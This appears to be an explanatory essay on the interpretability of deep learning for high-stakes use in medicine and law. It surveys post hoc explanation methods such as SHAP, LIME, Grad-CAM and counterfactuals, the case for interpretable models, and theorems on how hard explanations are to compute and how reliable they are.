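# Can Deep Learning Be Made Understandable Enough for High-Stakes Use in Law and Medicine?

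## What it means to understand a model, and who needs to

Deep learning builds prediction software from examples rather than hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts a large collection of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The finished collection, called a model, is then used to make predictions about new cases. In medicine, such models analyze scans and estimate a patient's risk of illness or death. For bail and parole decisions, American courts use risk assessments, which are scores that estimate a person's chance of being rearrested or failing to appear in court. Many of these are simpler statistical models, but they raise the same questions.

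A wrong prediction in law or medicine can lead to a person losing their liberty or their health, so the people involved want to know what the prediction is based on. Research on this question, known as interpretability or explainable AI (XAI), has produced many methods. Researchers still disagree about whether people can understand a deep network well enough for such uses, and about whether they need to.

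### How a deep network reaches a prediction

A network that estimates a patient's chance of having heart disease takes a list of numbers as input, such as age, cholesterol and maximum heart rate, or the brightness of every pixel in a scan. The first layer consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron has a weight, which is a number, for every input. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the total, commonly replacing it with zero if it is negative. The results go to a second layer, which does the same with its own weights, and so on through the network until a last neuron produces the estimate, a number between 0 and 1. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the network's error on a set of examples.

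Anyone who has the model's file can see all of this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* points out that anyone with the computer running a language model can see the neurons, the connections and which neurons activate, yet nobody really knows how the model works. A single weight has no meaning on its own. In a bedside point score, "two points for age over 75" is a complete statement. But a weight in the third layer of a network multiplies the output of a second-layer neuron that already mixes all the inputs, so its effect on the answer depends on thousands of other weights and on the patient. It may matter a good deal for one patient and, because some neurons output zero, not at all for the next. A person could repeat the whole calculation by hand and get the right answer without knowing the reason for it.

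Larger networks are harder to understand, but even a very small one can be difficult. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a toy network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. They note that human working memory holds around seven items. Leading image networks of the time had more than ten million weights.

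It is much easier to establish how well a model predicts than how it makes its predictions. The usual measure for risk scores is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If two out of five patients have a disease, there are six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. If the sick patient has the higher score in five of those pairs, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC also depends on who is in the sample. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite an example from fertility medicine in which many "obvious" cases in the sample inflated the reported AUC.

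A good score on past records can also hide a fault that matters in use. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that people ask for interpretability when test performance leaves out something they care about. He cites a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The pattern would therefore have improved the model's score on records from the same hospitals. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive.

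### Two kinds of black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses "black box" to mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. Deep networks are usually the first kind, while COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment widely used in American courts, is the second.

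Secrecy and complexity require different remedies. A court order or purchasing contract can require the disclosure of a secret model, and its formula may be short enough to check by hand. Publishing a network with ten million weights does not make it understandable, because even its designers cannot follow it. Wachter and colleagues list owners' reasons for secrecy as protecting trade secrets, protecting the privacy of other people in the data, and preventing applicants from gaming the formula. A hospital that buys a deep network from a vendor may well face both problems, and solving one does not solve the other.

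### Interpretable models, explanations and faithfulness

Interpretability has no settled definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which covers almost everything in the field. Lipton distinguishes narrower senses. One is that a person could step through the entire model in reasonable time. Another is that each part of the model, including each input and weight, has its own meaning. A linear formula with thousands of inputs fails the first test, and a compact neural network might do better. The second test is less reliable than it seems, even for linear formulas, because the weight on an input can depend on which other inputs are included. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending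 on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Rudin starts instead from how the model comes about. An interpretable model, in her sense, has a constrained form, chosen so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. With her co-authors she later wrote this down as an optimisation problem:

minimise (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × Penalty(f), over the models f that meet the constraint

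Here the zᵢ are the n training examples, the loss measures prediction error, and the penalty grows as the model becomes harder to follow, for instance with the number of inputs it uses. The constant C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for simplicity. The constraint and penalty differ by field. For structured data, meaning named columns such as age or number of past arrests, they usually favour models with few parts. This would make no sense for photographs, because nobody wants a classifier that uses only a few pixels. One such procedure produced a list of three rules that a defendant can apply to himself in a few seconds. The list predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

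Post hoc methods explain a trained model's predictions without changing the model, so their explanations may not match how it produced those predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual process, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. They consider a judge who sees a reoffending score with an explanation attached and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that an explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst case of all.

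People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation accurately reflects how the model works, since someone who already knew that would not need the explanation. Users making better decisions with an explanation doesn't prove it is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

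An explanation must also do more than reproduce the model's outputs. Rudin supposes a rearrest model that uses age and criminal history but not race. In American data both are correlated with race, so a second model could imitate the first fairly well with a rule based on the defendant's race. An explanation based on that rule, that the model predicts arrest because the person is black, would be false because the first model doesn't use race. Rudin argues more generally that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She favors models that are interpretable by design, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims of such interpretability also need checking. They cite attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to words. Researchers had presented those weights as a built-in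 explanation before others cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### How the common explanation methods work

The most widely used methods are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to a single prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players. The players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

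A two-input example appears in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) and its successor, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). A model gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 20, so a patient with both symptoms scores 60 points above average. To divide those 60 points between fever and cough, SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the expected score changes at each step.

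| Order of revealing | Expected score | Fever's share | Cough's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 20 → 40 → 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 20 → 40 → 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | | 30 | 30 |

When the researchers asked 34 people to divide the 60 points as they saw fit, the equal split was the most popular answer. For any number of inputs the rule is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

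where F is the set of all inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive division with three properties: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so as to rely on it more. The number of sets doubles with every added input, so in practice software approximates the sum.

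The formula does not define an "unknown" input. Suppose a model scores 80 for anyone with a fever and ignores cough, and that half the population has both symptoms and half has neither. The average score is 40, and a patient with both symptoms scores 40 points above it. One convention replaces an unknown input with values drawn from the whole population, which gives fever all 40 points and cough none. The other uses the average score among people who share the known symptoms. Because everyone with a cough also has a fever, knowing only about the cough raises the expected score to 80, so cough gets 20 points even though the model ignores it. Both conventions are in use, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that they agree only when the inputs are independent of one another. Their survey concludes that every feature attribution depends on such assumptions.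 This matters in court because, under the second convention, race can receive a share of the points in a score that does not use race.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed a different method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and the formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. In their example, LIME explains a model's prediction of flu by listing sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The formula holds only for inputs close to the original case. They acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear even there, no faithful linear formula may exist.

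SHAP and LIME can explain the same prediction differently, so a cardiologist who asks why a model rated a patient as low risk may get two different answers. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, ran both methods on one patient whom their heart disease model had rated as low risk. In both explanations, the slope of one segment of the patient's electrocardiogram raised the risk, by 0.14 and 0.19. SHAP attributed the largest reduction in risk to the type of chest pain (−0.15). LIME attributed the largest reduction to the absence of chest pain during exercise (−0.13), and only −0.02 to the type of chest pain.

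For images the usual display is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the pixels. Grad-CAM, the work of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), is a common way to make one. Image networks contain filters that respond to visual patterns, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid with high values where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM goes to the last layer of such grids and calculates how much the score for a chosen label, say "pneumonia", would rise if each cell rose slightly. It averages those figures over each grid to get one weight per filter, adds the grids together using the weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

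heat map = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ)

with Aₖ for the k-th feature map and αₖ for its weight. Software then stretches the result to the size of the picture. In two standard networks of the time the grid was 14 by 14, so a single cell covers about half a per cent of the image, which is coarse if the finding is a small nodule. Rudin has a more basic objection to saliency maps in general: they mark where the network draws its evidence and leave out what it does with it. She shows a photograph for which the map for "Siberian husky" and the map for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. On a chest X-ray, a warm patch over the lung would fit a network that had detected a tumour and equally one that had detected a piece of tubing.

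A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the result, rather than dividing credit among the inputs. In the example that Wachter and colleagues give, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and says it would have approved the loan at £45,000. Software finds such explanations by searching for an altered version of the person's data that gets the desired score and stays as close as possible to the original. The paper's measure of closeness divides the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adds up the results, which favours answers that change only one or two inputs. For a network that predicted diabetes, one woman's counterfactual was that her score would be 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level were 154.3. This describes how the network behaves, but because the method makes no use of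 causes, it doesn't show whether changing her insulin would alter her real risk.

Counterfactuals revealed that the law school network's predictions depended on race. For the black students in the sample, the closest version of their data with an average predicted grade had a different exam score and listed their race as white. The researchers found this dependence without examining the network's weights.

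### Who needs to understand what

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish global understanding, which covers the patterns a model uses in general, from local understanding, which covers the reasons for one decision. They point out that a bedside decision allows far less time for study than an inquiry into discrimination. People in hospitals and courts differ in which kind of understanding they need and how much time they have to reach it.

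A developer looking for faults mostly needs a global understanding of the model, though single cases can reveal how it works overall. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers; 99% of the training examples with that word belonged to the atheism group. A medical model that relies on patient ID numbers has the same kind of fault. An explanation need not be perfectly faithful to help a developer find such faults, because the developer can test any suspicion it raises.

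Clinicians have little time to judge a model's output for each patient. In the workshops and pilot study behind *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians found that explanations of single cases helped them trust the model, particularly when the highlighted factors agreed with their clinical knowledge. They also said that the charts could be confusing and slow to read. Agreement with clinical knowledge makes an explanation plausible, so trust based on it may have little to do with whether the explanation is faithful. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team that built a system to predict cerebral palsy and first gave clinicians its predictions without explanations to see what they would ask for. The developers had expected questions about the system's inner workings, but the clinicians wanted to compare its assessment with their own. The team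 proposed showing them which sections of the recording were linked to higher risk so that they could watch those again. According to *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025), physicians may also want to know how accepting or rejecting a system's advice would affect their exposure to lawsuits.

Patients' needs tend to be considered last. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that designing for the clinician can exclude the patient, whom the decision affects most. The developers interviewed for *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025) thought that clinicians should give patients information suited to their literacy, without causing needless anxiety. A patient deciding whether to consent probably has less use for a list of SHAP values than for knowing how much the recommendation depends on the model, how often the model is wrong for similar patients, and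 what the alternatives are.

A judge has to combine a score with facts it leaves out, and so needs to know what went into it. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes the score includes the seriousness of the charge will give it too little weight, and a chart of the factors the score does use would not correct the mistake.

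The defendant wants grounds to object. The simplest is a data-entry error. Rudin calculates that if a form has 130 items and clerks mistype one in a hundred, more than half of all forms contain an error. To find it, the defendant needs the recorded inputs and some indication of which ones mattered. Lipton argues that an explanation that supports a challenge should also make claims that someone could show to be false, and that there should be a way to change the decision if they are. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. The third aim works for loans but does little for a defendant whose score depends on age and past arrests, which he cannot change, so a counterfactual mainly helps him check the data.

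Regulators look at a product across all its users. The regulators in the medical device study were mainly concerned that clinicians could work with the explanations safely, and showed no strong interest in how the model decided a specific case. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that regulators and auditors may demand rigorous, formal documentation, which can conflict with the simplicity that end users want.

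### Four positions

On whether deep networks can meet these needs, four positions recur.

One view is that complexity makes explanation inherently hard. Wachter and colleagues doubt that it will ever be possible to give humans meaningful information about a large network's logic that they can understand, let alone to convey it to a layperson. They would give the people affected counterfactuals without explaining the network's internal logic.

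Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. She considers post hoc explanations inherently unreliable and denies that interpretable models generally have to be less accurate. She writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that required a complete black box.

Others think analysis of an existing network can become good enough. Jacovi and Goldberg regard strict faithfulness as a "unicorn" and want graded measures that would let researchers call an explanation sufficiently faithful for a given model, task or type of input. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, puts his hopes in mechanistic interpretability, the search for the internal parts of a network that produce its behaviour. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which opposes that programme, reports that he is optimistic about an "MRI for AI"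 within five to ten years.

The philosopher Alex John London holds that validated reliability is what matters in medicine, since doctors already rely on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a narrower version of this view, in which a system needs no explanation if people have studied the problem well enough, and tested the system enough in real use, to trust its decisions even though it sometimes makes mistakes.

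## Proofs that complex models are hard to explain

The case that complexity makes models inherently hard to explain is partly mathematical. Since 2020, computer scientists have proved theorems about what explanations of complex models can achieve and how much computation they need. Each theorem has its own definition of an explanation, and its relevance to hospitals and courts depends largely on that definition.

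### A perfect explanation would be the model itself

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a formal version of Rudin's argument that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation here is a second function, g, that approximates the model f and is simpler than it. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a function. The theorem is

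if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model. The proof is short. If g matched f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, and f would then have a program shorter than its shortest program.

The theorem guarantees only that an explanation will have at least one error. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has 1,073,741,824 possible combinations of inputs, and an explanation that failed on one of them would in practice mislead nobody. Rudin describes a much worse case, in which an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time. One explanation in ten is false, and the people who receive them cannot tell which. Both cases are consistent with the theorem, so only measurements on actual models can show how large the error is.

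A large network doesn't necessarily have a high K. A network with ten million weights might compute the same function as a list of three rules, and that list would be a short and perfect explanation of it. No general procedure can calculate K, so a hospital can't use the theorem to find out how far its own model could be simplified.

Rao derives larger errors for functions with no pattern. Suppose a coin flip decides the output for every combination of n yes-or-no inputs. The counting argument in the proof shows that, almost certainly, every explanation up to about 18% as long as the complete table of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The paper claims this for explanations nearly as long as the table, which is too strong, because an explanation that stored the first 60% of the table and answered "yes" to everything else would be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs. The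 bound also does not apply to useful models, since a model that predicts well for new patients cannot be patternless throughout.

The number of inputs is a more realistic obstacle. If a model's output never changes faster than some fixed rate, a table can explain it by dividing the range of each input into ten intervals and recording one output for each combination. The table needs 100 entries for two inputs and ten billion for ten. Rao shows that a table of this kind always suffices, and that its length grows roughly as (L/δ)ᵈ, where L is the maximum rate of change, δ the tolerated error and d the number of inputs. This is an upper limit on the length needed, and a model that ignores most of its inputs has a much shorter explanation.

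Explanations that cover only one region of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate there. A counterfactual such as "With two fewer arrests, the score would have been low" is narrower still, and it can be short and exactly true however complicated the model is. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can follow and negligible error. This conclusion is persuasive for explanations that stand in for the whole model, but much less so for statements about a single decision.

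### Three questions about one decision

A statement about a single decision can be exactly right, but finding it takes computation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how much it takes for models whose inputs and output are all yes or no. The paper defines three questions to ask about a case.

The minimum change is the smallest number of inputs one must flip to change the output. It amounts to a counterfactual explanation with distance measured in flips.

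A sufficient reason is a set of input values from a case that guarantees the model's output, whatever the other inputs are. For example, a model might rate a man as high risk because he is under 21 and has four prior arrests, regardless of everything else on the form. The full set of inputs is always a sufficient reason but explains nothing, so the goal is to find the smallest one.

Counting completions means fixing some inputs and counting how many ways of filling in the rest produce a yes. This gives the probability of a yes if coin flips decided the remaining inputs.

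A majority vote shows how the three work. The model outputs yes when at least two of its three inputs are 1, and the case has A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, so the output is yes. Flipping A alone changes it, so the minimum change is one. Fixing only A = 1 leaves four ways to fill in B and C, and three of them produce a yes. To find the smallest sufficient reason by hand, one goes through every subset of the inputs:

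| Inputs held fixed | Can the other inputs change the output? | Sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, if all three are 0 | No |
| A = 1 | Yes, if B and C are 0 | No |
| B = 1 | Yes, if A and C are 0 | No |
| C = 0 | Yes, if A is 0 | No |
| A = 1, B = 1 | No, C makes no difference | Yes |
| A = 1, C = 0 | Yes, if B is 0 | No |
| B = 1, C = 0 | Yes, if A is 0 | No |
| All three | Nothing is left to vary | Yes |

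The answer is A and B. Three inputs have only eight subsets, but 30 inputs have more than a billion. Each subset also has to be checked against every way of filling in the remaining inputs, and holding ten inputs fixed leaves 20 free, with 1,048,576 ways to fill them in. Checking every subset takes 3³⁰ runs of the model, about 206 trillion, or six and a half years at a million runs per second. For a form with 130 yes-or-no items, the number of runs has 63 digits.

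Complexity theory studies whether problems can be solved faster than by exhaustive search. It sorts them by how the time to solve them grows with their size. For problems in the class P, the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, which usually makes them practical to solve. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample that proves the answer is no, but nobody knows a method that settles every case quickly. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder. Even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly, they would be as hard as NP-complete problems are for an ordinary computer. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and researchers believe they are harder still.

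Barceló and colleagues compared decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer networks. A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which no question appears twice on any route. A decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never rejoin. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, like a bedside point score. A multilayer network is the kind of deep network described earlier.

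| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Fast (P) | Fast (P) | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast (P) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Fast (P) | Fast (P) | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Fast (P) | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Sufficient reasons are easy to find for a perceptron because each input supports or opposes the output by a fixed amount. A computer ranks the inputs by their support and adds them from the top until the remaining inputs could not reverse the result. Multilayer networks have no such ranking. For inputs of 0 and 1, a neuron that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as a logical NOT, and one that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) acts as an AND. Networks can therefore imitate any logical circuit, and questions about them can be as hard as the hardest problems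 that can be written as circuits.

These results assume that P differs from NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. A more serious objection is that they concern worst cases. They show that no fast method works on every network and every input, but a network trained on heart disease records may be nothing like the networks in the proofs, which were built to encode puzzles. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice.

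Depth also matters, but this cannot be shown with the ordinary complexity classes, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Using a finer theory, which treats the number of permitted flips as a separate, small quantity, the researchers proved that minimum change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. More generally, it is harder for networks with 9t + 27 layers than for networks with 3t + 3, for any t of at least 1, so the result does not show that 12 layers are harder than 6. The proof depends on a further unproved assumption, that the finer classes differ from one another, and on a limit on the number of digits in each weight.

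The table is hard to use as a ranking of interpretability. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which are widely considered interpretable. That task is easy for perceptrons, but counting completions is hard for them and easy for trees.

Much of the puzzle goes away in practice. Anyone can read a sufficient reason off a tree, because the answers along the path from the top question to the final box determine the output. Only the *shortest* reason is hard to find, and a tree that fits on a page has few enough questions for a computer to try every subset. A computer can also quickly find the shortest sufficient reason for a perceptron with thousands of inputs, far too many for a person to keep in mind. How easily a computer can find an explanation is therefore different from how easily a person can understand the model. Barceló and colleagues offer their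 measure as a test of whether common opinion about models has a mathematical counterpart, not as the right definition of interpretability.

### Approximate answers and restricted networks

Finding a smallest sufficient reason was already known to be hard when inputs are yes-or-no. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) showed that it is also hard for continuous inputs such as blood pressure, and that even approximating the smallest reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. With n inputs, no fast method can guarantee a reason within a factor of nearly √n of the smallest. For an image with 10,000 pixels, that factor is on the order of 100. Bassan and colleagues note that these limits do not directly apply to the running time of methods that give only a rough answer.

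Counterfactuals are hard to compute for similar reasons. The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed minimises the sum of the output's distance from the desired result and the size of the change to the input. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, proved that for networks with a single hidden layer, no fast method can guarantee a sum within an exponential factor of the minimum, unless P equals NP. The same holds for averages of many decision trees. Their proof covers yes-or-no inputs and does not settle the question for continuous ones. They also point out that rough methods often find useful counterfactuals, and call for research on average rather than worst cases. They think some types of model may be unusable in applications that need the closest counterfactual.

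A counterfactual can help a defendant even if it is not the closest one. If he is told that two fewer arrests would have given him a low score, anyone with access to the model can confirm this by changing the record and running the model once. He doesn't learn whether one fewer arrest would have been enough. There is no such quick check for a sufficient reason, because someone would have to show that no combination of the other inputs changes the output. Many of those combinations describe people who could not exist, such as a ten-year-old with 20 years of employment. Some researchers therefore require only that the output stay the same with high probability when the other inputs take realistic values, but finding the smallest reason of that kind is also hard.

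Explanations of a model's general behaviour can be easier to compute than explanations of a single decision. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) look for a set of inputs that is enough, on average over a dataset, to keep the model's predictions the same with a chosen probability. Their method starts with all the inputs and removes one at a time until no more can be removed. It is fast even for deep networks, and it works because knowing an additional input never lowers the average probability. For a single decision, an additional input can lower the probability, so the method may fail. They prove that no fast method can approximate the smallest sufficient set of inputs for a single decision within any bounded factor, unless P equals NP.

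An auditor may thus be able to get a guarantee that the person affected cannot, though only for the dataset the auditor used. The pattern does not hold for all models. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) found that for linear models, a set of inputs that is sufficient for every possible case is harder to find than a sufficient reason for one case.

Searching inside the network for an explanation is also hard. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes finding the smallest part of a network responsible for a behaviour as a known intractable problem, so researchers use approximations.

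Some of the difficulty disappears if developers restrict the network from the start. In a neural additive model, each input has its own small network, and the model adds up their outputs. No input can change the effect of another, so software can find the smallest sufficient reason with a modest number of checks. Developers may also let inputs interact, as age and blood pressure might in a model of stroke risk. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the smallest sufficient reason then becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of inputs. The efficient search still works if the interactions divide the inputs into small separate groups.

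They tested this on nine sets of structured data, using a verifier, which is software that proves how far a network's output can move when its inputs vary within a given range. Four of the nine come from criminal justice and medicine:

| Data | Model accuracy | Average share of inputs in the explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendant records | 68.0% | 19.7% | 40 seconds |
| Heart disease | 85.3% | 18.9% | 183 seconds |
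| Diabetes | 72.7% | 8.8% | 69 seconds |
| Breast cancer | 98.3% | 1.6% | 46 seconds |

On the COMPAS records, two methods that removed inputs one by one gave longer explanations, containing 31.5% and 23.7% of the inputs, and took 1,334 and 168 seconds respectively. These run times show that exact explanations can still be computed for small models with a suitable structure, despite the worst-case theorems. But the guarantee covers only small changes around each case. The breast cancer average is so low because, for many patients, no change within the permitted range altered the prediction, so no input had to stay fixed. This is reassuring evidence that the prediction is stable, but it gives a doctor little insight into why the model made it.

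Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead trained networks to give a sufficient reason along with each prediction. The network marks a set of inputs as sufficient, then predicts again from a copy of the case in which the unmarked inputs have other values. Training penalises the network for changing its prediction and for marking too many inputs. In their experiments on images and text, the networks produced short reasons faster than post hoc methods, with comparable accuracy. Training makes a reason more likely to be sufficient but does not prove that it is, so a hospital would still have to test it.

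### What feature attributions reveal about nearby cases

Feature attributions don't require searching through subsets for a short reason, and software can approximate them quickly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether people can use the resulting numbers to answer the questions they have about a model. A patient may want to know whether lowering his blood pressure would lower his predicted risk, and a developer may want to know whether a model's output depends on a watermark on an X-ray. Both questions are about how the model's output changes when one input changes slightly.

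Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over a reference group, known as the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, every input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the actual one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input along the way.

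A model with a single input shows the problem. Suppose it predicts risk from blood pressure, and the baseline has equally many patients at each of five readings. With only one input, completeness forces the attribution to equal the patient's score minus the average. Here are four possible models and the SHAP value each gives a patient with a reading of 120:

| Model near 120 | Score at 90 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | Average | SHAP value at 120 |
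|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 5 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 5 | 20 | +10 |
| Falling | 5 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 20 | +10 |
| Flat | 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 20 | +10 |
| Rising | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

A patient who sees +10 might conclude that lowering his blood pressure would lower his score. That is right for the first model, wrong for the second and irrelevant for the third. The fourth model behaves exactly like the first near 120, but its SHAP value is zero because it scores patients far from 120 differently. The attribution correctly measures how this patient's score compares with the average, not how it would change if his blood pressure did.

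The theorem generalises this. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone performing a hypothesis test, who sees only the attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the case, such as rising or falling. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity the probability of ruling it out when it is absent, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its output,

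specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, which is as good as the best possible rule. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, the proof constructs a model that has both by adjusting what the model does further away. This requires a class of models flexible enough to contain the adjusted versions. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour correctly.

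The researchers offer two kinds of evidence that the problem isn't confined to models contrived to make SHAP unhelpful, which addresses an objection its defenders could raise. The first is a calculation for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

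The other is an experiment on eight standard datasets, five of structured data and three of images, with ten trained networks for each. The researchers varied individual inputs by up to 10% of their range in each direction and recorded how the output responded. They then tested whether attributions could predict both whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On structured data, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME and the plain slope of the output, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

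None of the eight datasets contained patient or court records. The image tests treated single pixels as inputs, whereas a radiologist would ask about a whole region. SHAP's designers meant it to divide up a prediction, not to forecast how the prediction would change. But people do read attributions as such forecasts, including in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took attributions near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival results.

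Correlated inputs also make it hard to rank inputs by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a proof checked by the computer program Lean, that no full ranking of such inputs can be both faithful to the model and stable when developers retrain it. In a lending example with 20 retrained models, the explanation method SHAP can rank income first for about half of the models and the ratio of debt to income first for the other half. Each ranking may still be faithful to its own model, because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. A defendant can therefore use such a ranking to learn how the court's current model scored him, but it is not evidence about the causes of crime.

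For questions about nearby cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a direct approach: change the input, run the model again, and repeat. They prove how many runs this takes to find out whether an input matters. If the output never changes faster than a rate L, and one wants to detect an effect of size ε when the input moves by up to δ, then n random trials never give a false alarm and detect the effect with probability of at least

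1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each trial has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five trials find it 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs vary together. The researchers calculate that testing ten pixels of a watermark with more than 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. A hospital with a fast model could manage that, but not an exhaustive test of a whole image. The guarantee also depends on knowing L, which developers of ordinary networks rarely know. And it requires running the model at will, which a defendant can't do if the model's owner keeps it secret.

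## Why a simple model can often match a complex one

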